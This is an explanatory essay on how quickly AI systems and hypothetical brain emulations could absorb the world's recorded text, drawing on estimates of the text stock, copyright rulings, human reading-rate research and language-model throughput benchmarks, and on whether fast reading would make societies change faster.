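# How fast a digital mind could absorb recorded knowledge, and how fast that could change a society

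## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. Since the 1960s, scientists, novelists and philosophers have put forward versions of the idea that such a mind could quickly absorb the world's recorded knowledge (whatever people have written down or otherwise stored in a form that others can read), and that society would then change quickly too. These two claims need to be judged separately. The speed of absorption depends on computers and learning, but social change also depends on laboratories, firms, laws and habits, so even a mind that learned everything in an afternoon might not change a country quickly.

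The term "digital mind" covers two very different things: AI systems, which already exist, and whole brain emulations, which nobody has made. A whole brain emulation, or upload, would be a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an estimate that running one at the speed of a living brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 arithmetic operations per second. The width of that range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the computation required.

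Neither kind has to be conscious to count as a digital mind here, because how fast a system reads does not depend on whether it is conscious. Some writers do make consciousness part of the definition. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, uses the term for systems with subjective experience, and the median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle.

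### Six steps from library to society

For a digital mind to transform a society by reading, six things have to happen.

1. Access: the mind has to obtain the material. An archive that nobody has scanned and a file on a company's private server are both recorded knowledge, and a machine may be able to reach neither.
2. Reading: it has to process what it obtains. The usual measure is throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by one machine or by many together.
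3. Retention: what it has read has to stay available, in memory or somewhere it can look.
4. Discovery: it has to find in the record something that people had not worked out, or at least bring known results to people who lacked them.
5. Application: someone has to turn the finding into a drug, a machine or a policy that works. This usually takes materials and trials, and often tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but have not put, or cannot put, into words.
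6. Adoption: firms, households and governments have to start using the thing. Economists call its spread from first use to ordinary use diffusion.

Access, reading and retention make up the claim about learning. The claim about social change needs discovery, application and adoption as well.

Because each step mostly waits for the one before it, making one step enormously faster may barely speed up the whole process. Computer scientists express this with Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for the narrower case of a program divided among many processors. If a fraction f of a task becomes n times faster, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. For example, if reading and thinking took up 90% of the time between a question in medicine and a new treatment in use, which is surely too high an estimate, making them 10,000 times faster would make the whole process 9.99 times faster.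 Making them a million times faster would still make it just under 10 times faster. The remaining 10% is the bottleneck, the slow step that limits a process however fast the other steps become.

Sotala also records a reply to this. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems rather than just finishing the old ones sooner. By analogy, a society with many fast minds might wait nearly as long as before for any single treatment but have far more treatments under way at once.

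### What "absorbing" text means for a language model

The AI systems most relevant to the claim about learning are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Software first splits text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the parameters hold a compressed, imperfect record of the text, along with whatever grammar, facts and patterns of inference helped to predict it.

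The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use. A user can still give the model new text, up to the limit of its context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. A model with a long contract in its context window can answer questions about clause 14 from the text itself. But the contract does not change the parameters, and a new session starts without it. Retrieval works around the limit by using a program that searches a collection when a question arrives and copies the passages it finds into the context window.

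Saying that a model has "read" a library might mean that the library was in its training data, that the text fits in its context window, or that a search program can fetch any page on request. Training is by far the slowest of these and the only one that changes the model. Retrieval requires no reading in advance, but it returns only what the search matches. An emulation would use none of these methods unless someone gave it a search engine. It would read through simulated eyes, and remember or forget through changes in simulated synapses.

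### Where the claim came from

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, set out an early and careful version of the idea in his book *Libraries of the Future* (1965). Tavosanis (2017), in *Libraries, Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, considers it probably the first fully developed view of how people might use computers to deal with the body of human knowledge. Licklider estimated the size of that body and expected machines to be able to process all of it before the century ended, provided that people defined what "mulling" over it should mean. That condition is important because Licklider was confident about storage and speed, which engineers knew how to improve, but left open how a machine that had read everything would think of something new.

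*Summa Technologiae* (1964), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, describes science as a channel that carries information from nature to civilisation, with a capacity set by the number of scientists. Lem estimated that the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, and that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. At those rates, thirty years would bring eight times as many scientists but twice as many discoveries, cutting discoveries per scientist to a quarter. Scientists cannot outnumber people, so growth in their number has to end. Lem called that point the "information barrier" and placed it thirty to seventy years ahead, between the mid-1990s and the mid-2030s. Lem's calculation rests mainly on the number of scientists, whereas Lee Billings, in Nautilus' *The Book No One Read*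 (2014), describes the barrier as a limit on what human brains can interpret.

Lem considered artificial scientists as a way out, but their number could not grow forever either, so even a large number of them would only delay the crisis. He thought a real solution would require extracting information directly from nature, without passing it through any human or electronic brain. He also remarked that if theoretical science stopped, existing but unused results would sustain technological progress for about another hundred years. This estimate implies that a tireless reader would find a great deal of unused value in the existing record, but also that industry takes a very long time to apply scientific knowledge.

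The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) linked fast minds to fast societies in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with a later book. He suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Machines would relax that limit because their components could run much faster than neurons, and each new copy would start with all the knowledge its predecessors had gathered. A mind far beyond the human level could then develop many technologies quickly, from medical nanotechnology to self-replicating space probes. This conclusion depends on brain power being the main limit. If experiments, construction or public consent set the pace in some field, more thinking will speed that field up much less.

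Three years later Sotala sorted the possible advantages into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation among copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year. On communication, Sotala notes that people understand less when they read or listen too fast, and that more processing power could plausibly raise the limit. If skills come in separable modules, one mind could also master a skill and pass it to all the others. But Sotala adds that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and that nearly everything else depends on how easily minds can be modified. Emulations might do badly here, because engineers could copy a brain before anyone understood it well enough to alter it.

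The best-known version of the claim is in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could exceed ours: by doing what a human mind does but much faster, by combining a great many smaller minds, or by thinking in a qualitatively better way. The simplest example of the first, "speed superintelligence", is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. A speed-up factor is the number of times faster a process runs than it did before, or than a person performs it. At a factor of 10,000, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A falling teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet, and Bostrom inferred that it would prefer to work with digital objects because physical ones would seem so slow.

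In a separate passage of the book, Bostrom imagined an AI system that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old at the speed of TextRunner, a research system of the time that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. The imagined system would have mastered the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He used the term "content overhang" for a stock of material that exists before there is a mind able to use it. In the same pages, he warned that emulations would inherit some of the memory limits of the people they copied. Reading a whole library is of little use to a mind that forgets the early material before it reaches the end, and he thought emulations might need redesigned memories before they could learn without limit.

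An online reading group discussed this chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, a session held the year the book appeared. One participant objected that a system that reads so fast would surely have read most of the internet before it reached human level, while it was learning to read. That objection still holds up. Another participant answered that the order hardly matters, because a machine with superhuman speed and memory will surpass people as soon as the quality of its thinking matches theirs. A further suggestion was that the ability to read might appear suddenly, with weaker systems unable to read at all.

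Language models have mostly borne out the objection. They learned to read by training on a large part of the internet, so their knowledge and competence grew together from one model to the next. No model became fully competent before it began absorbing public text. An overhang may remain in material not used in training, such as private files and unscanned archives.

### The argument today

The fullest recent statement of the claim is in *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually everything. Their argument starts from the fact that an AI system's complete code is available to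 its engineers, who can therefore run it on any computer that is powerful enough, speed it up, pause it, and copy it together with its memory. These advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. People also gain from better computers, but AI systems gain more, so the gap between them widens.

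Their paper tabulates six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Today's AI systems and emulations stand in different positions on them.

| Advantage | AI systems today | Whole brain emulations (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Yes: language models take in several books in seconds | A human reading pace times the speed-up factor |
| Speed of internal processing | Yes, and it rises with computing power | Only on hardware that runs the brain model faster than life |
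| Working memory and memorisation | In part: models memorise large parts of the internet but handle very long contexts poorly | Human limits, unless engineers redesign the model's memory |
| Independence from any particular computer | Yes | Yes, as with other software |
| Copying without loss | Yes, including the memory state | Yes, including the person's memories |
| Sharing what one copy learns with the rest | Yes, between models of identical design | Speculative: it would require merging what separate brains had learned |

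Existing AI systems thus already have most of the items on the list, without brain emulation. Only emulations would have all of a person's abilities sped up by the same factor, an advantage the list omits. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would keep learning from experience as the original person did, and could complete a year's apprenticeship in under an hour if its workplace and colleagues ran equally fast. Language models' abilities are more uneven. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning (continuing to acquire knowledge and skill after training) and robust planning among the clear practical weaknesses of today's models. Bostrom's factor of 10,000 therefore does not apply to language models, which may take in a book thousands of times faster than a person does without learning a job thousands of times faster.

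Fast input might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can process far more information than they can take in or communicate. A machine that takes in everything at high bandwidth may never need such abstractions, and so may never form them. Training on human writing appears to pass on some of ours, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it passes on enough.

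Genewein and colleagues also describe limits that no amount of intelligence removes. The physical world runs in real time, so where simulations are not precise enough, as with living bodies, economies and whole societies, experiments can go no faster than the processes they study. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Groups add further delays, since companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them, according to the notes to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier session of the same reading group. Given these limits, Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes may describe the future better than a single leap, and they allow that AI might turn out to be a normal technology to which societies can adjust.

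Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is among the most optimistic about speed and has put numbers on both claims. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposes that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, which is ten to twenty times the usual rate. A later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes millions of copies of a model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though perhaps limited by the response time of the physical world. At that speed, the copies would do the work of at least tens of millions of people. Amodei's estimate for progress is at most a twentyfold speedup, so even on his account most of the gain in thinking would not make society change faster.

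## How much recorded knowledge exists and how much a machine can reach

Nobody has counted the world's recorded knowledge item by item, so estimates multiply a number of documents by an average length. They differ mostly because some cover library holdings and others cover web pages. The central estimates range from about 25 trillion tokens for the world's libraries in the 1960s to about 3,000 trillion for everything people have put online, including private messages.

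### Counting the libraries

Licklider estimated how many characters the documents in the world's libraries contained, counting each document only once. A first estimate, based largely on the size of the Library of Congress, was 2 × 10^14. In 1963 Senders made a more careful estimate by multiplying the number of distinct library items by their length, and got between 3.8 × 10^13 and 3.8 × 10^14 characters. At 12 bits (binary digits) per character, that is 4.6 × 10^14 to 4.6 × 10^15 bits. Licklider saw no need to resolve such "small" discrepancies. He rounded the total to 10^14 characters, or 10^15 bits, and estimated that it doubled every 15 or 20 years.

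A token averages about four characters of English, so Licklider's total comes to 25 trillion tokens and Senders's range to roughly 10 to 95 trillion. Licklider also expressed his total as 100 million books of a million characters each, assuming 5,000 characters a page and 200 pages a book.

Licklider assigned about a tenth of this total to science and technology, and a tenth of that to "solid" work, which left out popularisations, ephemeral items and contributions from unqualified sources. He divided the solid part among 1,000 subfields, which gave each a literature of about 1,000 books. These shares were guesses, and his only check was that the result seemed about right for subfields such as information theory.

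A generation later, the computer scientist Michael Lesk repeated the exercise in *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, written in about 1997. He traced the usual figure for the Library of Congress, 20 terabytes, to the assumption that it holds 20 million books at one megabyte each. Twenty terabytes of text is about 5 trillion tokens.

### Counting the web

The most detailed recent estimate starts from web pages. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, used the size of Google's index to stand for the part of the web that search engines can find. They put it at about 250 billion pages. From Common Crawl, an open archive of copied web pages, they estimated that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and they took a token to be four bytes. The calculation is then

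tokens = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token.

The central values give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. Because the inputs are uncertain, Villalobos and colleagues ran simulations that drew each one from a range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1,200 billion. The method also, oddly, shows Google's index staying roughly the same size for a decade, although people put up new pages all the time. Dead links may account for some of this.

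As a check, Villalobos and colleagues made a second estimate based on how much text people upload instead of the number of web pages. Using the reported user numbers of large online platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled that figure to the number of internet users in each year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text on closed platforms and in private messages, so they treat it as an upper bound on the size of the indexed web.

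The best-known figure adjusts for both quality and repetition. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the paper, puts the "effective stock" of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. Applied to 510 trillion tokens, those shares leave roughly 50 to 200 trillion. Repetition raises the estimate, because a model can train on the same text several times and keep improving, though by less each time. Villalobos and colleagues allowed repetition to multiply the value of the text by up to five.

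The 300 trillion figure therefore measures how much training the text can support, including repeated passes over the same pages. The amount of different, usable text is a good deal smaller.

| Estimate | What it covers | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider, "solid" science and technology, 1960s | A hundredth of library text | 0.25 |
| Lesk, Library of Congress, about 1997 | 20 million books | 5 |
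| Licklider, all libraries, 1960s | Every document once | 25 (Senders: 10 to 95) |
| Villalobos and colleagues, Common Crawl | Copied web pages | 130 (100 to 260) |
| Epoch AI, effective stock | Usable public text, with repeated passes | 300 (100 to 1,000) |
| Villalobos and colleagues, indexed web | Pages that search engines list | 510 (130 to 2,100) |
| Villalobos and colleagues, whole web | Public and private online text | 3,100 (1,900 to 5,200) |

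If libraries had kept doubling at Licklider's rate, they would have held between 200 trillion and 400 trillion tokens by 2025. Epoch AI's central figure falls within that range, but the match means very little because Licklider's total excludes web pages and a web count misses any book that nobody has put online.

### How much of the text is knowledge

These totals measure the volume of recorded material, not the amount of knowledge in it. If one paper announces a result and another refutes it, a library with both has two papers but at most one finding. Copies also inflate the count. Lesk guessed that the average printed sheet existed in 100 copies, and web pages repeat one another so much that removing duplicates measurably improves the models trained on them.

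Filtering for quality does not solve this. Villalobos and colleagues consider one collection higher quality than another of similar size if training on it produces a better-performing model. A filter built on that test will remove spam and garbled pages, but it may well keep a fluent account of a theory that chemists gave up in 1900.

Two rough estimates suggest that only a small share of recorded text is carefully made. Licklider put solid science at 1% of library text. Lesk estimated that people worldwide wrote about 160 terabytes of new text a year, of which books and newspapers made up perhaps one terabyte, or less than 1%. Licklider's figure covers accumulated text while Lesk's covers a year's output, and neither had much evidence to work from. Even if expert work makes up a few per cent of text, a mind interested only in established findings has far less to read than the headline totals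 suggest.

The remainder still has some value, at least to a language model. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which well-filtered web text produced better models than hand-picked collections of books and papers did. Ordinary writing shows how people explain things, argue and make plans, and a model seems to need a lot of it.

The amount of text is also no longer a good measure of how much people write. By 2024 OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Much of that stays in private chats, but some ends up on web pages, where it adds to the token count but mostly restates what people had already written. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose variety and drift away from human writing, which is called model collapse, so developers try to filter such text out.

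A great deal of recorded knowledge is not text at all. Lesk reckoned that the Library of Congress would fill about 3,000 terabytes if one added its photographs, maps, films and sound recordings to its books, which leaves the books with less than 1% of the space. Villalobos and colleagues convert the web's images into the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video into 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Scientific measurements are larger still. They cite a 2015 forecast that by 2025 genomics would add between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year, and even the low end is over a thousand times the plain text of the indexed web. Bytes are a poor guide to content here, since most of a genome repeats what is in every other genome. But a reader of journal articles sees only the authors' conclusions, and the raw data may support others. (What people know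 and have never recorded in any form is a separate gap.)

### What keeps a machine out

A machine cannot read a sheet of paper until someone has scanned it and software has turned the image into characters. For published books, one scan can stand for every copy, which limits the work. Archives are harder because a court register or a firm's old correspondence may exist in a single handwritten copy, in a building whose catalogue lists only the box.

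Much digital text is behind a login. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media posts and private messages each total on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, several times the public stock. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate the senders' privacy, social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and the text is split among rival companies. Their estimates are based on web pages and large online platforms, so they give little idea of how much text companies and governments keep in internal files. A firm can let an AI system search its own files, but the knowledge then stays within that firm.

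Some AI developers pay for access to paywalled material. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on public material from the internet and on datasets it licensed from other companies, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

Website owners can also refuse to have their text copied. Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy each page they find. Most large sites post a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers may copy. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some sites also block unwanted ones. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how restrictions on crawling changed across about 14,000 web domains. In one year, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection drawn from Common Crawl, and about 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.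 Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

Those figures end in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the level in late 2026, but they show that the loss was greatest among sites that people keep up to date. Older archives still hold copies made before a site restricted access, so the restrictions mainly cut off new text. There may be less new text anyway if people who can ask a chatbot stop posting answers in public.

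A whole brain emulation would run into most of the same obstacles, since they depend on who holds the text and on what terms.

### Copyright in the American courts

Copyright determines whether a company may use text it can easily download. In the United States, this depends on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. By mid-2026, authors, news outlets and other copyright owners had brought dozens of cases against AI companies.

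The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books it took from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic had taken millions of books. It then agreed to settle, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

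At 120,000 tokens a book, the titles in the settlement come to about 58 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the stock of text estimated by Epoch AI. The settlement was compensation for piracy, not a licence fee, so it is an imperfect guide to the market price of books. But at $3,000 each, the 100 million books in Licklider's estimate would cost $300 billion.

A second ruling that month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also favoured the AI company. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, so neither decision settles whether other companies' training is fair use. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had similarly concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not.

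The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a search engine to compete with Westlaw, a legal database, using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld a ruling for Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and rejected Ross's fair use defence.

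Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not write new text. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) cites this as a difference between the case and the suits against chatbot makers, and the judges also stressed the point. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to try the court's reasoning in those suits almost at once.

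Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Copyright covers wording and leaves facts free for anyone to use, but a one-sentence statement of a legal rule is hard to separate from the rule itself. If courts protect many such sentences, developers of machines that learn by reading will have to find the same facts in sources they may lawfully copy.

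A more direct test is under way in New York, where copyright owners are suing OpenAI. In late October 2026 the two sides were arguing over OpenAI's request for a ruling without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that a working market in licences for AI training already exists, and that unlicensed copying therefore does measurable harm. If the court accepts this, developers may have to pay for a lot of text that they now take from the web for free.

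### Training sets and the forecast that text would run out

Some developers have published how much of the stock they used. Villalobos and colleagues report that the 2024 training sets for DBRX and Meta's Llama 3 contained 12 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI and Google did not publish sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the paper estimates them at around 13 trillion tokens, based on estimates of the computing power used.

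DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and reported a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2026). The larger model, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion. The data includes mathematics, program code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. The company filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated text to reduce the risk of model collapse. Little else is public about where the data came from. NVIDIA's listing for the August version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, gives the data collection method as "undisclosed".

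V4-Pro's training set of 33 trillion tokens is between a sixth and two thirds the size of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek licensed some of its data, which was never part of the public web. The training set is 11% of Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens, but that total includes repeated passes over the same text.

Epoch AI has twice forecast when developers would run out of text for training language models. Its 2022 analysis expected them to use up high-quality text by 2024. The predicted shortage did not occur, and the 2024 revision set a later date for two reasons. Filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and papers, which made the estimated supply of good text about five times larger. Researchers had also found that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once, which multiplied the effective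 supply by another two to five.

The revised forecast compares the stock with the size of training sets, which had been growing 2.4-fold a year. It gives an 80% chance that a single training run will use as much text as the effective stock contains between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers could reach that point sooner by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it takes less computation to run afterwards. The forecast date was 2027 with moderate overtraining and 2025 in the most extreme case.

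By late 2026 the forecast period had begun, and none of these disclosed training sets was close to the limit. Growth at 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have produced a set of about 86 trillion in 2026, well over twice the size of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Starting from 33 trillion, training sets would reach 300 trillion in late 2028 at that rate, or around the end of 2031 at about 1.5 times a year, the rate implied by the growth from Llama 3 to V4. Two models from two companies are weak evidence for a trend, and other developers may have larger, undisclosed collections. The forecast is still unresolved, though the published figures don't support its most extreme version.

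Models could keep improving after developers run out of new human-written text. Epoch AI calculates that training larger models on the same text could bring as much improvement as about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. Developers could also train on text that models write, which works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Paying people to write more is hardly practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

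Adding every closed platform and private message could raise the raw stock of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. If demand multiplies by 2.4 every year, even the tenfold gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate shifts the date of the shortage by only about two years and eight months.

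## How fast people and machines read

The average adult reads English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read fiction slightly faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. In the units used for language models, 238 words a minute is about 5.3 tokens a second.

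At about 240 words per minute, a 100,000-word book takes seven hours to read. Someone who read for eight hours every day for sixty years would finish about 25,000 such books, or 3.3 billion tokens. The 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek V4-Pro's training set would take about 10,000 such lifetimes to read.

For a long time, textbooks gave the normal reading rate as 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traces that figure to early experiments, many of which used short or easy passages. In 1901, for example, the psychologist Huey timed twenty university students on pages of an interesting novel and got averages of 321 and 355 words a minute. Several later tests with harder texts produced rates well under 300.

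Eye movements partly limit reading speed. A reader's eyes stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop, or roughly 280 words a minute. Commercial courses promise far more, but reviews of the research have found that nobody reads at over 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. According to Education Progress, laboratory readers have managed at most about 800, with print of the best size.

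The brain's handling of language may limit reading speed more than the eyes do. Listening involves no eye movements, yet people follow recorded speech well only up to about 275 words a minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading and listening directly and found that people's silent reading rate was very similar to their most efficient listening rate. This suggests that the same language limit applies to both. If so, a whole brain emulation that received text directly might read little faster than one that used simulated eyes.

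### What 10 bits a second measures

People look even slower if we measure information instead of words. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about 10^9. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can pick out one possibility from 2^10, or about 1,000.

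Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard of 30 keys might suggest about 5 bits for each keystroke, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average. The sum is then

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

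Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Meister put the same result another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second.

Slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors memorise a Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. The cube can be in any of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, with the hands playing little part. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes averaged only 4.9 bits a second.

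Ten bits a second is a round number for a fairly wide range. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. Applying their typing calculation to Brysbaert's average reader gives about 20.

The figure for the senses comes from the eye, whose 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. The brain uses about one in every 100 million of those bits to decide what to do. Estimates for the stages in between vary widely. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits a second, whereas *The restless brain* gives 1 million, of which only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. That paper also cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness.

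Critics mainly object that the 10-bit figure leaves out most of what a nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, calculates that describing the body's joint positions takes about 465 bits a second. That figure assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, described ten times a second.

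Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why the two figures are compatible. Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke does not, however many muscle signals are involved. Meister accepts that unconscious processing might carry more information, but says in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that nobody has shown a case. Even Sauerbrei finds the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and reading for understanding is a conscious task.

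A harder problem is that the rate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated from the accuracy of the responses that the mental process that selects and prioritises information handles only 3 to 4 bits a second.

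For the same reason, dividing a computer's data rate by a typist's 10 bits a second gives a meaningless speed-up factor. A home internet connection of 100 million bits a second would come out 10 million times faster than the typist, but its rate includes predictable and useless bits, which the typist's rate excludes. Four characters of English, for example, take up 32 bits in a computer file but carry only about 4 bits of information by Zheng and Meister's measure. Counting tokens avoids this problem and makes the comparison fairer, because the same text is measured in the same unit for both.

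Some people hope that brain implants will lift the human limit. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow a link between people and computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through an implant, no faster than he could by telephone. Jiang is a little less definite, saying that implants can bypass slow or damaged muscles and reduce errors, and that nobody has measured whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the brain. But a person still has to form each intention and confirm it before it counts as something they meant. An emulation would avoid this problem only because its whole brain would run faster, so it would form and confirm intentions faster too.

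### Reading into the context window

When a user gives a language model a long document, the model must process all of it before it starts to answer. Because every token of the document is already available, the chips can process thousands of them at once. For each token, they compute and store intermediate results that the model uses to process later tokens, but they don't change the model's parameters.

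LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, published in August 2026, reports detailed measurements of how fast the model processes a prompt. The tests used servers, called nodes, with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. The H20 has much less computing power than Nvidia's newer chips, but many companies still use it. Two nodes together processed a prompt of about 262,000 tokens at 16,900 tokens a second. That works out to 8,450 tokens a second per node, the best per-node rate in the tests and roughly 1,600 times as fast as a person reads. The two nodes took 8 seconds to process a prompt half as long, about the length of a 100,000-word book.

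LMSYS also reports reading a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds on four nodes, or 32 chips. Together they read 23,970 tokens a second, about 6,000 per node. Two nodes needed 79.2 seconds for the same prompt, so doubling the hardware cut the time by 45%. On prompts of about 4,000 tokens, four nodes were slower than two. Each node handled some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, and a short prompt does not supply enough work to keep all four busy.

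Very long documents are also slow because processing each token involves comparing it with the tokens before it, so a token near the end takes more computation than one near the beginning. DeepSeek reduced this computation in V4 by compressing the stored results for earlier tokens. Some layers merge the results for every 4 tokens into one and then consult only the most relevant of these, while others merge the results for every 128. With a million tokens in the context window, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored results.

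A model that can take in a million tokens may not use them all reliably. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro on finding the right one of eight similar items scattered through a long text. It scored above 0.82 out of 1 on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, but only 0.59 at a million.

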